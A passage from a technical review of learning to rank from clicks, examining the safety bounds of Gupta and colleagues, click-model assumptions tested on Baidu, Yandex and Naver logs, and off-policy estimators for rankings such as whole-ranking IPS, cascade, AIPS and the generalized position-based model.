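The 1 in the new term comes from assuming that utility is at most 1, which Gupta calls safe for normalised measures. Expected clicks on a page of five results can exceed 1, so users of the theorem have to check that the assumption holds for their own measure. The replacement bound with K · Z does not need this assumption because it already covers variation between queries.

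### What the simulations found

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets with expert relevance labels: Yahoo! Webscope, MSLR-WEB30k and Istella. They simulated clicks on five-result pages with the position-based model, so the simulated users behaved exactly as assumed in the proof. The clicks were sparse and noisy, with relevance ranging only from 0.20 for documents with the worst label to 0.30 for those with the best.

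They scored policies by NDCG@5, the DCG of the top five results divided by the highest DCG possible for the query. The first four rows of the table give average scores over ten runs with 400 logged searches. The last two rows give the approximate number of searches each method needed to match the logging policy.

| | Yahoo | MSLR | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.677 | 0.435 | 0.635 |
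| Plain IPS | 0.659 | 0.389 | 0.576 |
| Safe method (exposure penalty) | 0.677 | 0.434 | 0.635 |
| Penalty on whole rankings | 0.617 | 0.359 | 0.449 |
| Searches to match logging, plain IPS | 1,100 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Searches to match logging, safe method | 125 | 350 | 400 |

The safe method needed 89% to 97% less data than plain IPS to get back to the logging policy's level of performance. Its caution did not visibly reduce performance later on. After a billion searches, the two methods were within 0.001 of each other on every dataset.

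The penalty on whole rankings backfired. Gupta and colleagues assumed the methods did not have access to the exact logging policy during training, so every method had to estimate that policy's behaviour from the log. They think the penalty then pushed the learner to copy the particular rankings that happened to be in the log.

For the same reason, the safe method was itself worse than the logging policy until it had between 125 and 400 searches, and at 400 it was only level with it. If the logging policy were fully known during training, nobody would have to estimate its behaviour, and Gupta and colleagues suggest the initial dip might then disappear.

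### Testing the guarantee with numbers

These results are good, but the theorem does not explain them. The examination probabilities 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25 add up to Z = 1.46. Relevance is between 0.20 and 0.30, so any full page of five results gets between 0.29 and 0.44 expected clicks.

At 400 searches and δ = 5%, the penalty for the logging policy itself is

√( (1.46/400) · 19 ) ≈ 0.26

If the estimate for the best possible ranking is exactly right, the published formula guarantees it a utility of 0.44 − 0.26 = 0.18. The restored term subtracts another 0.22, so the corrected formula guarantees less than zero. Even the worst page in the simulation earns 0.29, so neither guarantee is informative.

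If the logging policy has a utility of 0.35, reducing the penalty to 5% of that takes about 90,000 searches with the published formula and about 300,000 with the corrected one. The correction is too severe for this simulation, because utilities between 0.29 and 0.44 have a variance of at most 0.005 across queries, far below the 1 that the thesis allows for. The estimate of 90,000 is therefore more accurate. The safe method matched the logging policy with a few hundred searches.

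The method protected the simulated users by pulling the new policy towards the logging policy, and δ set the strength of that pull. Gupta and colleagues tried values of δ from 0.1 down to 0.00001. At 0.1, the results were very close to those of plain IPS, which needs thousands of searches on two of the datasets to stop doing harm, so a nominal 90% guarantee gave almost no protection. This does not contradict the theorem, because the bound is so loose that it holds however badly the policy performs. At 0.00001 they saw no disadvantage, though the penalty for the logging policy at 400 searches would then be about 19, on a scale that ends at 0.44.

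### Trust bias and the doubly robust estimator

The 2023 proof covers only IPS and the position-based model. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues extended it to the doubly robust estimator and to trust bias, where users also click irrelevant items near the top. The metric weight of an item is now the average of aₖ + bₖ over the positions in which the policy displays it, and D compares these weights instead of exposures. With probability at least 1 − δ,

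U(π) ≥ Û_DR(π) − (1 + max_k bₖ/aₖ) · √( (2Z/N) · ((1 − δ)/δ) · D(π) )

The 2 appears because the doubly robust correction compares clicks with predicted clicks, and both vary, since the prediction depends on the position in which the logging policy displayed the item. The factor in front arises because the estimator divides by exposure, which averages only aₖ, while the metric's weights average aₖ + bₖ. Trust bias is strongest at the first position, where the simulations set b₁ = 0.65 and a₁ = 0.35, so the factor is 1 + 0.65/0.35, or about 2.86.

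The metric weights add up to Z = 3.74. At 400 searches and δ = 5%, the penalty for the logging policy is 1.70, which is more than the 1.483 the logging policy scored in total in Oosterhuis's Yahoo simulation with the same click parameters. Reducing the penalty to 5% of that total would take about 210,000 searches, before any correction for the missing term.

At δ = 0.95, the setting of the main experiment, the penalty is about 0.09, 19 times smaller than at δ = 0.05. The method still caught up quickly with the logging policy, whereas the 2023 method had behaved like plain IPS at δ = 0.1, a nominally much stricter setting. The two simulations differ in their clicks and estimators, so the same δ can give very different amounts of protection.

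The 2024 proof had the same gap as the earlier one, and the thesis restores a term here too. The thesis prints this term with a plus sign in the theorem, but the minus sign at the end of the proof is correct. The correction again assumes that utility is at most 1, but Oosterhuis's value of 1.483 exceeds that limit. The proof would still hold if utility had a variance of at most 1 across queries, but someone would have to show that it does.

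The theorem also assumes that every aₖ and bₖ is known. Gupta and colleagues state this assumption and add that the guarantee may fail if users do not follow the trust-bias model, if the parameters are wrong, or if someone manipulates the clicks. Small errors matter most at the first position, where a₁ is 0.35. If the engineer's value of b₁ is off by 0.05, the estimated relevance of an item that always stood there is off by 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14. The penalty does not allow for this, because it measures only random error.

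### When the same log chooses the policy

Even a perfect click model would leave a further gap in the guarantee. Cantelli's inequality limits the chance of error for a policy fixed before looking at the log. But the method searches for the policy with the highest score on that log, and a high score is partly due to luck.

Suppose that 20 policies are equally good and have equal penalties, and that each estimate has an independent 5% chance of overshooting by more than the penalty. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Whenever this happens, an overshooting policy has the highest score and the learner picks it, so the bound for the chosen policy fails 64% of the time. The problem is usually milder in practice, because Cantelli's inequality is conservative and similar policies have similar errors, but the proof does not cover the policy that the company releases.

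The same issue affects the predictions in the doubly robust estimator. The 2024 proof treats R̂(d) as fixed, but a relevance model is normally trained on the same clicks that the estimator then uses.

A uniform bound closes the gap because it holds for all candidate policies at once. The 2015 theorem of Swaminathan and Joachims is a uniform bound, but the 2023 and 2024 theorems are not. The problem also arises outside search. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) addresses it in training from human feedback. The paper proves a theorem for fixed parameters, notes that developers often select parameters after seeing the data, and adds a second theorem for that case.

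The simplest uniform bound divides δ among the candidates. For 1,000 candidates and an overall δ of 5%, each policy gets 0.005%, which makes the penalty from Cantelli's inequality 32 times as large. With inequalities of the Hoeffding or Bernstein type, the penalty is only about 1.8 times as large, because their failure probability falls exponentially as the penalty grows. But these inequalities require a limit on how large a single weighted reward can be, or some substitute for one. Counting candidates also doesn't work for a neural ranker, which has infinitely many possible settings, so the bound needs another measure of how much choice the learner had.

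Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, give both kinds of bound side by side. They study a system that chooses one action per user, with known logging probabilities and no click model, and they limit the largest error in the estimated distribution of rewards. For a fixed policy the main term contains log(8/δ). For the whole class it contains

log(20/δ) + d · log(n · K²)

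where n is the number of log entries, K the number of actions and d the complexity of the class.

Suppose a log has 100,000 entries, the logging policy chose among ten actions with equal probability, d = 20 and δ = 5%. The error limit is then 0.22 for a fixed policy and 1.95 for the whole class. An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so the limit for the whole class is uninformative. Reducing it to 0.2 would take about 12 million entries.

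Wan and colleagues also prove that if the error limits hold for every policy at once (a uniform bound), the policy with the highest lower bound falls short of the best policy by at most twice the best policy's error limit, times a constant that depends on the measure. Replacing the best policy with the logging policy in their proof gives deployment safety, with a margin of twice the logging policy's error limit. This margin does not depend on errors in the estimates of other policies.

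PAC-Bayesian bounds charge for choice in a different way. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a prior, which for simple problems is just a reference policy μ. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖μ), a measure of how far the learned policy has moved from the prior. Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits*, give a short proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all policies at once,

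|U(π) − Û(π)| ≤ s / (8Nε²) + [ KL(π‖μ) + ln(2/δ) ] / s

Here ε is the smallest probability with which the logging policy chose any action, and s is a positive number that the analyst must also fix in advance. The main result removes s with little loss.

Suppose a website chose among ten banners at random for 100,000 visitors. With the logging policy as the prior, δ = 5% and s = 219, the error limit is 0.044 for keeping the logging policy and 0.055 for always displaying one banner. The second limit holds even if the analyst picks the banner after looking at the results. Policies that adapt to each user can differ much more from the prior, and their error limit is then higher.

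*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) argues that this approach suits offline learning because the logging policy is a natural prior. The penalty in the bound is then small for policies close to the production system, whereas a capacity term such as d is the same for every policy in the class. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) extends such bounds to repeated releases, where the learner pools the data from all earlier policies. For models with many parameters, PAC-Bayesian bounds usually cover a policy that draws its parameters at random from a learned distribution, so they do not directly cover a single trained network.

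KL and the divergence D both discourage departures from the logging policy, D to account for the variance of one policy's estimate and KL to account for choosing among many policies after seeing the data. A uniform version of the ranking guarantee would need to account for both. A company can avoid having to account for the choice of policy by making that choice on one part of the log and computing the fixed-policy bound on another. Either way, the estimate still has to be right on average, and for exposure-weighted clicks that depends on the click model.

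## Do real users behave as the click models say?

Real users do not behave exactly as click models predict. Studies of search logs suggest that people read the page in different ways and that some stop after one good result, and the position-based model allows for neither. It is harder to tell whether this makes the rankings worse, because a model that is wrong about users can still put results in the right order.

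### Which click behaviour can an estimator correct?

Most research on learning from clicks begins with a click model and derives an estimator for it. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, instead started from the form that nearly all these estimators share and asked for which users they could be correct. These estimators give an item a score for each log entry, f(1, x) if the user clicked it and f(0, x) if not, where x describes how the page displayed the item. The estimated relevance is the average score. In IPS, for example, a click at position k scores 1/aₖ and a missing click scores 0.

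If the item always appears in the same way and gets a click with probability P, the average score tends towards

f(0, x) + P · [ f(1, x) − f(0, x) ]

This is a straight-line function of P, so it can equal R(d) for every possible relevance only if P is a straight-line function of R(d). The position-based and trust-bias models both meet this condition. The cascade model, in which users read from the top and stop at their first click, also meets it, because the chance of a click is R(d) times the chance that the user clicked nothing higher up, which depends only on the other items.

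Oosterhuis also gives a plausible kind of user who does not meet it. These users read the whole page and choose one result, with probabilities proportional to relevance:

P(click on d) = R(d) / (sum of the relevances on the page)

If the other results have relevances that add up to 0.5, items with relevance 0, 0.5 and 1 get clicks with probability 0, 0.5 and 0.67. Scoring each click as 1.5 and each non-click as 0 gives, on average, the correct relevance for the first and last items but 0.75 for the middle one. No pair of scores gets all three right.

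This limits what anyone can prove, but it doesn't necessarily make the rankings worse. If all the results for a query appear on one page, every click rate has the same denominator, the total relevance on that page, so sorting by click rate gives the correct order. The order can be wrong when results appear on different pages. Suppose A has relevance 0.4 and appears with results whose relevance adds up to 0.5, while B has relevance 0.5 and appears with results whose relevance adds up to 1.5. Users click A 44% of the time and B only 25%, so sorting by click rate puts A above B even though B is more relevant.

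The alternative is to fit a click model to the log and take the relevances from it. Oosterhuis found no comparable limit on the behaviour this approach can handle, but also no general guarantee for it. In one example, the position-based model is exactly right, and the log shows A and B in both orders in the top two places and C and D in both orders in the bottom two. The clicks fix A's relevance at 0.9 and B's at 0.8, but C's could be anything from 0.4 to 1, so the log doesn't determine whether C belongs at the top or below B.

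### When does a wrong model change the order?

Suppose the position-based model has the right form, but the engineer uses âₖ where the true examination probability is aₖ. An item that always stands in position k then gets the estimated relevance

R̂(d) = R(d) · aₖ / âₖ

If the engineer overstates every probability by the same factor, all the estimates shrink by the same factor and the order stays the same. Two items change places only if the errors at their positions differ by a larger factor than their relevances do. For example, if aₖ/âₖ lies between 0.8 and 1.25 at every position, an error can reverse two items only when the better one is less than 1.56 times as relevant as the other. It could therefore reverse items with relevance 0.6 and 0.5, but not 0.8 and 0.4. Under trust bias, a wrong value for bₖ also adds (bₖ − b̂ₖ)/âₖ to the estimate, whatever the item's relevance, so it can place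 an irrelevant result above a relevant one.

If a click model's errors in estimating relevance don't change the order of the results, users see the same ranking. These errors can still invalidate a safety guarantee, because a lower confidence bound on utility is calculated from the values of the estimated relevances. Studies of real logs therefore need to measure both whether a model predicts clicks and whether it ranks well.

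### What the Baidu logs show

Baidu-ULTR is a public dataset from the Chinese search engine Baidu, with more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022 and expert relevance labels for about 7,000 queries. In the paper that introduced it, four standard corrections for position bias did no better overall than training on raw clicks.

*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons to doubt that result. A random ordering of the labelled documents scored higher than any of the published rankers. The original IPS experiment used position-bias values from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's users. About a fifth of the documents were placeholders without useful content.

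After cleaning the data, the team estimated position bias in four ways. The estimates were broadly similar and showed a strong preference for the top of the page, so there was bias to correct. The team then trained rankers on 1.8 million sessions, with and without corrections. The table gives results for rankers whose inputs came from a language model they had trained on the clicks. "Pointwise" training fits each result separately, "listwise" training fits the whole page together, and LambdaRank weights pairs of results by how much swapping them would affect ranking quality.

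| Ranker | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) | DCG of top ten on expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.944 | 6.69 |
| Pointwise, raw clicks | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Pointwise, IPS | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Pointwise, two-tower model | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| Listwise, raw clicks | – | 7.84 |
| Listwise, IPS | – | 7.89 |
| LambdaRank, raw clicks | – | 8.23 |
| BM25 | – | 9.54 |

Correcting for position improved click prediction. The improvement was larger with the two other sets of inputs, where the two-tower model (described below) cut the error from about 0.25 to 0.23. The corrections made little difference to performance on expert labels and sometimes reduced it. Switching from pointwise training to LambdaRank, with no correction, improved it far more. BM25, a word-matching formula that doesn't use clicks, beat every ranker trained on them. Even rankers that had the BM25 score among their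 inputs reached at most 7.81.

Corrections had larger effects when the team used them to train the language model itself, but they did not consistently improve the results. With pointwise training, the two-tower model raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, while IPS lowered it to 6.30, which is worse than random order.

These results could have explanations other than a badly wrong position-based model, and Hager and colleagues (2024) discuss several. Experts may disagree with the users who clicked, because those users had their own context and needs. The experts labelled documents from the top 1,000 candidates, whereas the clicks came only from the top ten. Fewer than 13% of the labelled queries appeared in the training log. Baidu's own ranker was also strong, which left less room for improvement. The study corrected only for position, and another team had reported better rankings after also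 using the height and media type of each result. Hager and colleagues limit their conclusions to this dataset.

They do not find more complex user behaviour a fully satisfying explanation either. In earlier studies, corrections based on the position-based model still improved rankings when users behaved in more complicated ways, though by less than corrections based on the correct model. Oosterhuis likewise argues that small inaccuracies in a click model often do not matter, and points to gains in live search and recommendation systems.

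The click-prediction column is more relevant to a guarantee about expected clicks, and there the simple model did predict better than a model with no position bias. But the proofs require the correct examination probabilities, which is a much higher standard than beating that baseline.

### Users who stop after one good result

In the position-based model, a user clicks every relevant result they examine. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*. In their sample of Baidu sessions with clicks, about two-thirds had one click, a third had two, and only 1.2% had more. They suggest that people often leave good results unclicked because they have already found what they need.

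Few clicks are consistent with the position-based model, which predicts them if people examine little of the page. A second finding is stronger evidence against the model. The team grouped sessions with only one click by the position of that click, and trained a separate ranker on each group. Sessions with a click in fourth place produced better rankers than those with a click in second or third, even though there were far fewer of them. The team's explanation is that three results typically fit on a phone screen, so someone who scrolls to the fourth has probably rejected the first three, whereas someone who clicks the second may have passed over a good first result. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sessions also came from different queries.

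This kind of mismatch between a click model and real users can change how results are ranked. A good result gets fewer clicks below another good result than below a poor one, and correcting for position alone cannot make up for the difference.

Yu and colleagues then trained rankers on 485,342 sessions and scored them by NDCG@10 on expert labels. Training on raw clicks gave 0.495, and IPS gave 0.493. Their method, which also weights each session by an estimate of how likely its page was to attract any click, reached 0.502. The improvement was statistically significant but small, so this correction removed little of the difference between clicks and expert labels in these logs.

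### Users who read differently

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, estimated how often each of 5,168 users of a commercial search engine examined each position. Some groups of users looked mainly at the first result, some read well down the page, and some seemed to prefer the middle positions. The individual estimates must be noisy, with about 58 sessions per person, but the researchers report that the groups resemble those in earlier work.

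A correction based on the average user still works if everyone enters the same mix of queries, but not if a query comes mostly from users who examine results unusually often or rarely. Suppose users in general examine the second position 40% of the time, but those who enter this query do so 50% of the time. They will click a result in that position with relevance 0.8 in 40% of searches. Dividing this click rate by the average examination rate of 0.4 gives an estimated relevance of 1.

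Niu and colleagues measured the loss in ranking quality in simulations on the Yahoo dataset, using ten groups of users with different reading habits and different queries. The table shows NDCG@5 after a million sessions.

| Method | Examination rates known | Examination rates estimated from clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Raw clicks | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| IPS for the average user | 0.677 | 0.659 |
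| IPS for the users behind each query | 0.706 | 0.700 |
| Trained on true labels | 0.713 | 0.713 |

With the true average rates, the wrong model did slightly better than no correction. When the team had to fit those rates to the clicks, it did worse than no correction. It still beat the logging policy in both cases, so here the misfit reduced the improvement but did not make the new policy unsafe. This is partly because the team had trained the logging policy on 1% of the labels, which made it easy to beat.

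The varied reading habits in the real log add to the doubts about the independence step in the 2023 proof by Gupta and colleagues.

Some clicks are meant to promote a particular item and do not come from ordinary users. A seller may click on their own product or pay others to, and a program can do the same at scale. There is no reason to expect a model of how people look for relevant results to fit such clicks, and they can easily change the ranking because they are aimed at one item.

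### How the logging policy can magnify an error

Two-tower models are popular in industry. One neural network (a "tower") produces a number γ for the item and another produces a number θ for the position. The model adds them and converts the sum into a click probability:

P(click on d at position k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₖ + γ_d))

After training, the company ranks by γ alone. Several teams had noticed that such models rank worse when they learn from the logs of better rankers, which is a problem for companies that keep improving their rankers. One proposed explanation was that a good ranker confounds position with relevance by putting relevant items at the top, so the model cannot separate their effects.

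Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, separated two problems. The log may contain too little variation to determine the parameters, as with results C and D above. Items do not necessarily have to change places, because similar items in different positions can also link those positions together. The second problem remains even when the log has enough variation. At the best fit, the model's errors cancel out for each item:

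Σₖ π₀(d, k) · ε(d, k) = 0

Here π₀(d, k) is the probability that the logging policy puts item d in position k, and ε is the true click probability minus the predicted one. A similar equation holds for each position. If the model can match users exactly, every ε is zero and the logging policy has no effect on the result. Otherwise, the logging policy determines which errors count most.

With the position-based model, the logging policy can change how two items rank even when users behave the same way. Suppose users examine second place 80% of the time when the result there has a picture and 40% when it is plain text, but the model has only one examination probability for second place. Pictures and text are equally relevant on average. If the logging policy fills second place with pictures half the time, the fitted probability is about 0.6. If it does so 90% of the time, the fitted probability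 is about 0.76. A text result in second place with relevance 0.8 gets clicks in 32% of searches, so its estimated relevance is 0.53 with the first log and 0.42 with the second. An item with relevance 0.5 that always stands first, where everyone looks, ranks correctly below the text result with the first log but incorrectly above it with the second.

In simulations with a million sessions, Hager and colleagues (2025) limited the two-tower model in three ways. In one, the logging policy used 136 features of each document and the model used only the first 100. All three limits biased the estimated position effects, and the bias grew as the logging policy became less random. A policy that put the worst documents first caused just as much bias as a good one, so the policy's ranking quality was not the cause. Without these limits, the logging policy made no difference.

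Part of the original puzzle came from how researchers simulated strong logging policies. They sorted documents by expert labels, which a model cannot fully reproduce from the documents' features. Replacing this sorting with a trained ranker greatly reduced the effect. The models' errors in these experiments were in how they represented relevance. The simulated users always followed the two-tower formula for position, so the experiments don't show what happens when users deviate from it, which is the case that matters most for safety guarantees.

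Hager's 2026 thesis includes both this study and the Baidu one. The same mechanism may be relevant to Baidu's logs, where, according to the 2024 study, results had probably changed position because the ranker was responding to information missing from the dataset. Models trained without that information have the same kind of limitation as the model with 100 features.

### Predicting clicks on a new ranking

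A click model can fit the log well and still fail when the ranking changes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Click Models to Policy Distributional Shift*, Deffayet, Renders and de Rijke first compared click models on logs from two other search engines, Yandex in Russia and Naver in South Korea. They measured click prediction by perplexity, where 1 is perfect, and ranking by NDCG@10 on expert labels.

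| Model | Yandex perplexity | Yandex NDCG@10 | Naver perplexity | Naver NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain click rate of each document | 1.321 | 0.816 | 1.141 | 0.895 |
| Position-based model | 1.318 | 0.762 | 1.145 | 0.874 |
| Neural click model | 1.272 | 0.746 | 1.137 | 0.869 |

The neural model predicted clicks most accurately but produced the worst rankings. On Naver, the method with the highest NDCG (0.917) ignored clicks and only counted how often the old ranker had displayed each document, giving more weight to higher positions.

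Deffayet and colleagues think this happens because the old rankers were good. A method that copies the old ranker's preferences scores well on expert labels without correcting any bias. The raw-click rankers on Baidu may score well for the same reason, so a comparison on expert labels may understate what a click model has learned about users.

Copying stops working when the task is to predict how a different ranking would do. Suppose A and B again have relevances 0.4 and 0.8, but the logging policy already puts B first, and users examine second place 40% of the time. B gets clicks in 80% of searches and A in 16%. Raw click rates put the two in the right order, but they predict 0.96 clicks per search however the page arranges them. Putting A first would produce 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72, so the prediction for that page is a third too high.

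Deffayet and colleagues also simulated policy changes for six types of click model. The models often behaved differently on rankings unlike those they had learned from, sometimes unexpectedly, and this affected the policies learned with them. A search for the best-scoring policy favours policies that these errors overrate, just as it favours policies whose estimates are high by chance.

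## Can randomised logging replace assumptions about users?

Randomised logging can replace a click model, but in practice only when a page has no more than a handful of possible rankings. The system has to choose each ranking at random, record the probability of that choice, and give every ranking the new policy might display some chance of being shown. With more possible rankings, this takes so much data that most methods still rely on assumptions about users.

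### Weighting whole rankings

Suppose a search engine displays ranking y with known probability π₀(y), and a new policy would display it with probability π(y). For each page, the log records an outcome r, such as the number of clicks or the money spent. The estimate of the new policy's utility is

Û(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ π(yᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ) ] · rᵢ

Let m(y) be the average outcome when users see ranking y. For one query, it takes two lines to prove that the estimate is right on average:

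E[ (π(y)/π₀(y)) · r ] = Σ_y π₀(y) · [ π(y)/π₀(y) ] · m(y)

= Σ_y π(y) · m(y) = U(π)

The proof places no restriction on m(y). Users may read from the bottom up, click only on pictures, or leave after one good result. But m(y) must be the same under both policies, so users must respond to a given page the same way before and after the release.

When item A is always shown above item B, the log is consistent with a relevance for B of either 0.8 or 0.32, depending on how often users examine second place. If the engine had chosen the order by coin toss, pages with B first would have averaged 0.96 clicks per search in the first case and 0.72 in the second. Comparing the average clicks for each order would then be enough to tell which does better, without a click model.

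This method can estimate only outcomes that the log records, such as clicks and sales, and not relevance. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (Kiyohara, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) applies DCG's position weights to logged rewards and calls the result DCG. If the rewards are clicks, this is a DCG of clicks, which includes clicks that results received only because they were ranked near the top.

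### How many records match

Ten items can fill five positions in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 ways. If the logging policy chose among these rankings uniformly at random and the new policy always shows the same ranking for a given query, the two policies' rankings match in about 33 of a million records. Each matching record gets a weight of 30,240, and the rest get zero.

If users would click something on 60% of the new policy's pages, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.6 × 30,240 / 1,000,000), or about 0.13. Part of this error comes from variation in the number of matches, which could easily be 27 or 39 instead of 33. Dividing the estimate by the average weight removes that part, reducing the error to about 0.085. In *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*, London, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) apply this correction to a method that weights each position separately. They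 prove that the bias it introduces shrinks in proportion to 1/N, provided that rewards are bounded and the weights have finite variance.

A safety guarantee needs a lower confidence bound as well as an estimate. Kiyohara and colleagues (2025) use one for single recommendations that also works for whole rankings. With probability at least 1 − δ,

U(π) ≥ z̄ − √( 2 · ln(2/δ) · V(z) / (N − 1) ) − 7 · z_max · ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1))

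Here z is the weighted outcome of a record (with a cap on the weight), z̄ is its average, V(z) is its sample variance and z_max is its largest possible value. If the policy is fixed in advance and outcomes are never negative, the guarantee holds however users respond to a page.

In the example, with a million records and δ = 5%, the two penalties are 0.37 and 0.26. The lower bound is below zero, so it provides no guarantee. Ten million records would raise the bound to about 0.46.

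The engine could instead choose at random among ten complete rankings for each query, including the production ranking. A log of only 100,000 records would then contain about 10,000 matches, and the lower bound would be about 0.58. But the log could not be used to evaluate policies that use any other ranking.

Randomising also shows users worse search results while the engine collects data. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) note in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that large companies often avoid random policies because they consider them inefficient and risky.

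### Assuming that fewer items matter

More records match if only part of the page has to match. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under the Cascade Behavior Model* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2022) describes two assumptions that allow this. Under the independence assumption, a click at position k depends only on the item there. Under the cascade assumption, it can also depend on the items above, but not on those below. The table gives the expected number of matches in a million uniformly random records, again with ten items and five positions.

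| Method | Items that must match | Position 1 | Position 3 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ranking | All five | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Cascade | Position k and above | 100,000 | 1,389 | 33 |
| Independence | Position k only | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The cascade assumption therefore helps most at the top of the page and not at all at the last position. The exposure-based IPS used in learning to rank assumes even more than independence, because it also uses clicks at one position to predict clicks at another.

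The independence method predicts clicks wrongly if users read from the top, click the first relevant result and leave. Suppose the new policy puts a result with relevance 0.5 in second place, below one with relevance 0.8. Users get past the first result 20% of the time, so they click the second on 10% of pages. In the log, the result above it had relevance 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half, so users clicked the second result on 25% of pages. The independence method therefore predicts 25% for the new policy, however much data is logged. Adding the 80% for the first result gives a prediction of 1.05 clicks per page, even though these users click at most once.

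The cascade method correctly predicts clicks by these users, but not by users who read the whole page and choose one result with probability proportional to its relevance. Such users might click the same first result 50% of the time when the results below it are weak and 25% of the time when they are strong. If the log contains both kinds of page equally often, the cascade method predicts a 37.5% click rate for the first result, whatever the new policy puts below it.

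The estimator that Kiyohara and colleagues proposed in 2022 also uses predicted rewards, as the doubly robust estimator does. It is unbiased under the cascade assumption even when the predictions are poor, and good predictions reduce its variance. Good predictions do not make it unbiased for users who break the assumption.

### Does adaptive weighting have to know how users behave?

Users differ, so one assumption for everybody is either too strong for some or needlessly weak for others. Adaptive IPS (AIPS; Kiyohara et al., 2023) gives each log entry its own table of which positions affect the click at position k. It weights that click by the probability that the new policy shows the items in those positions, divided by the same probability under the old policy. The method could treat one user's clicks as independent and another's as a cascade.

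According to the paper's abstract, AIPS "can be unbiased under any complex user behavior". The proof assumes that the table of influences is observed for every log entry, but no log contains it. A guessed table also keeps AIPS unbiased if it includes every real influence. The only guess certain to include them all is that every item matters, and AIPS then reduces to whole-ranking weighting.

In practice, AIPS divides users into groups by their recorded characteristics and gives each group the behaviour model with the lowest estimated total error (squared bias plus variance), whether or not that model is the true one. In the paper's toy example, the true model has no bias and a variance of 0.5, so its error is 0.5. A wrong model with a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3 has an error of 0.31, so AIPS would choose it. This makes sense for estimation, but a safety guarantee would also need a limit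 on the bias, which AIPS does not provide.

In the main simulations, the team chose behaviour models using a noisy estimate of bias that drew on data from the new policy. A company has no such data before release. In a test on a shopping site, the team chose the models using only the log. The site filled six positions from two kinds of product module, so only 64 pages were possible. AIPS was the most accurate method in 76 of 100 resamplings of 1,979 log entries.

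*Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (Iguchi and Kishimoto, 2026) adds predicted rewards to AIPS and compares the methods on simulated users with mixed behaviour. The table gives the results for 32,000 records and eight positions.

| Method | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ranking | 0.0001 | 1.423 | 1.423 |
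| Independence | 7.836 | 0.001 | 7.837 |
| Cascade | 1.597 | 0.098 | 1.695 |
| AIPS, behaviour learned from the log | 1.205 | 0.151 | 1.356 |
| AIPS with predicted rewards | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.105 |

AIPS's squared bias did not shrink with more data. It was 0.99 with 1,000 records and 1.21 with 32,000. The variance of whole-ranking weighting halves whenever the log doubles in size, so at 64,000 records its error should be about 0.71, well below that of AIPS. Whole-ranking weighting would need far more data to match AIPS on longer pages, where its variance was 796 with 14 positions and 8,000 records.

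Adding predicted rewards removed most of the bias in this simulation, though the new estimator's squared bias was still 1.02 with 14 positions. The proof that the estimator is unbiased still requires observed behaviour. The results show that good predictions can make up for a wrong behaviour model, but a company would have to know that its predictions were good.

### Borrowing clicks from other positions

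Researchers at Amazon Music and Radboud University took a different approach. Knyazev, Bellini and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Position-Based Model*, weight a click on item d at position k by

Σⱼ F(j, k) · π(d, j) · aⱼ / [ Σₖ′ F(j, k′) · π₀(d, k′) · aₖ′ ]

where π(d, j) is the probability that the new policy puts d in position j, and aⱼ is the probability that users examine that position. F(j, k) sets how much clicks at position k count when predicting clicks at position j. If F is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise, the examination probabilities cancel and this is the independence method. If F is 1 everywhere, it is exposure-based IPS.

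The estimate is unbiased for almost any F if users follow the position-based model and every aₖ is correct. Otherwise, using clicks at one position to predict clicks at another carries errors in these assumptions into the estimate. For example, if users examine second place 40% of the time and the engineer assumes 50%, predicting second-place clicks entirely from first-place clicks overstates them by 25%.

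The method chooses F to minimise an approximate upper limit on the total error, so the engineer has to state how wrong each aₖ might be. Most of the tests set this estimate at 1.5 times the actual error, which was known only because the users were simulated. Other multiples also worked, unless they were far too high or too low.

Knyazev and colleagues also simulated users whose likelihood of examining a position depended on the item there, which violates the position-based model. The method remained about as accurate as before. But no result affected clicks on another, so these users still satisfied the independence assumption, and the tests did not cover people who stop after one good result.

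*Efficient Offline Learning of Ranking Policies via Top-k Policy Decomposition* (2026) discusses POTEC, a method that reduces variance without assumptions about users by weighting clusters of actions instead of single actions. Its bias stays low if a reward model correctly predicts the differences in reward between actions in the same cluster, a condition called local correctness. A company that doubts its click model may also doubt this reward model.

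### Rankings and items that the log never contained

Whole-ranking weighting assigns zero value to rankings that the logging policy never displayed. Tanaka and colleagues prove that it therefore underestimates a new policy's value by exactly the amount those rankings contribute. In their example, the logging policy always displays one ranking of three items, and the new policy displays that ranking only 10% of the time, so the estimate leaves out the value from the other 90% of pages.

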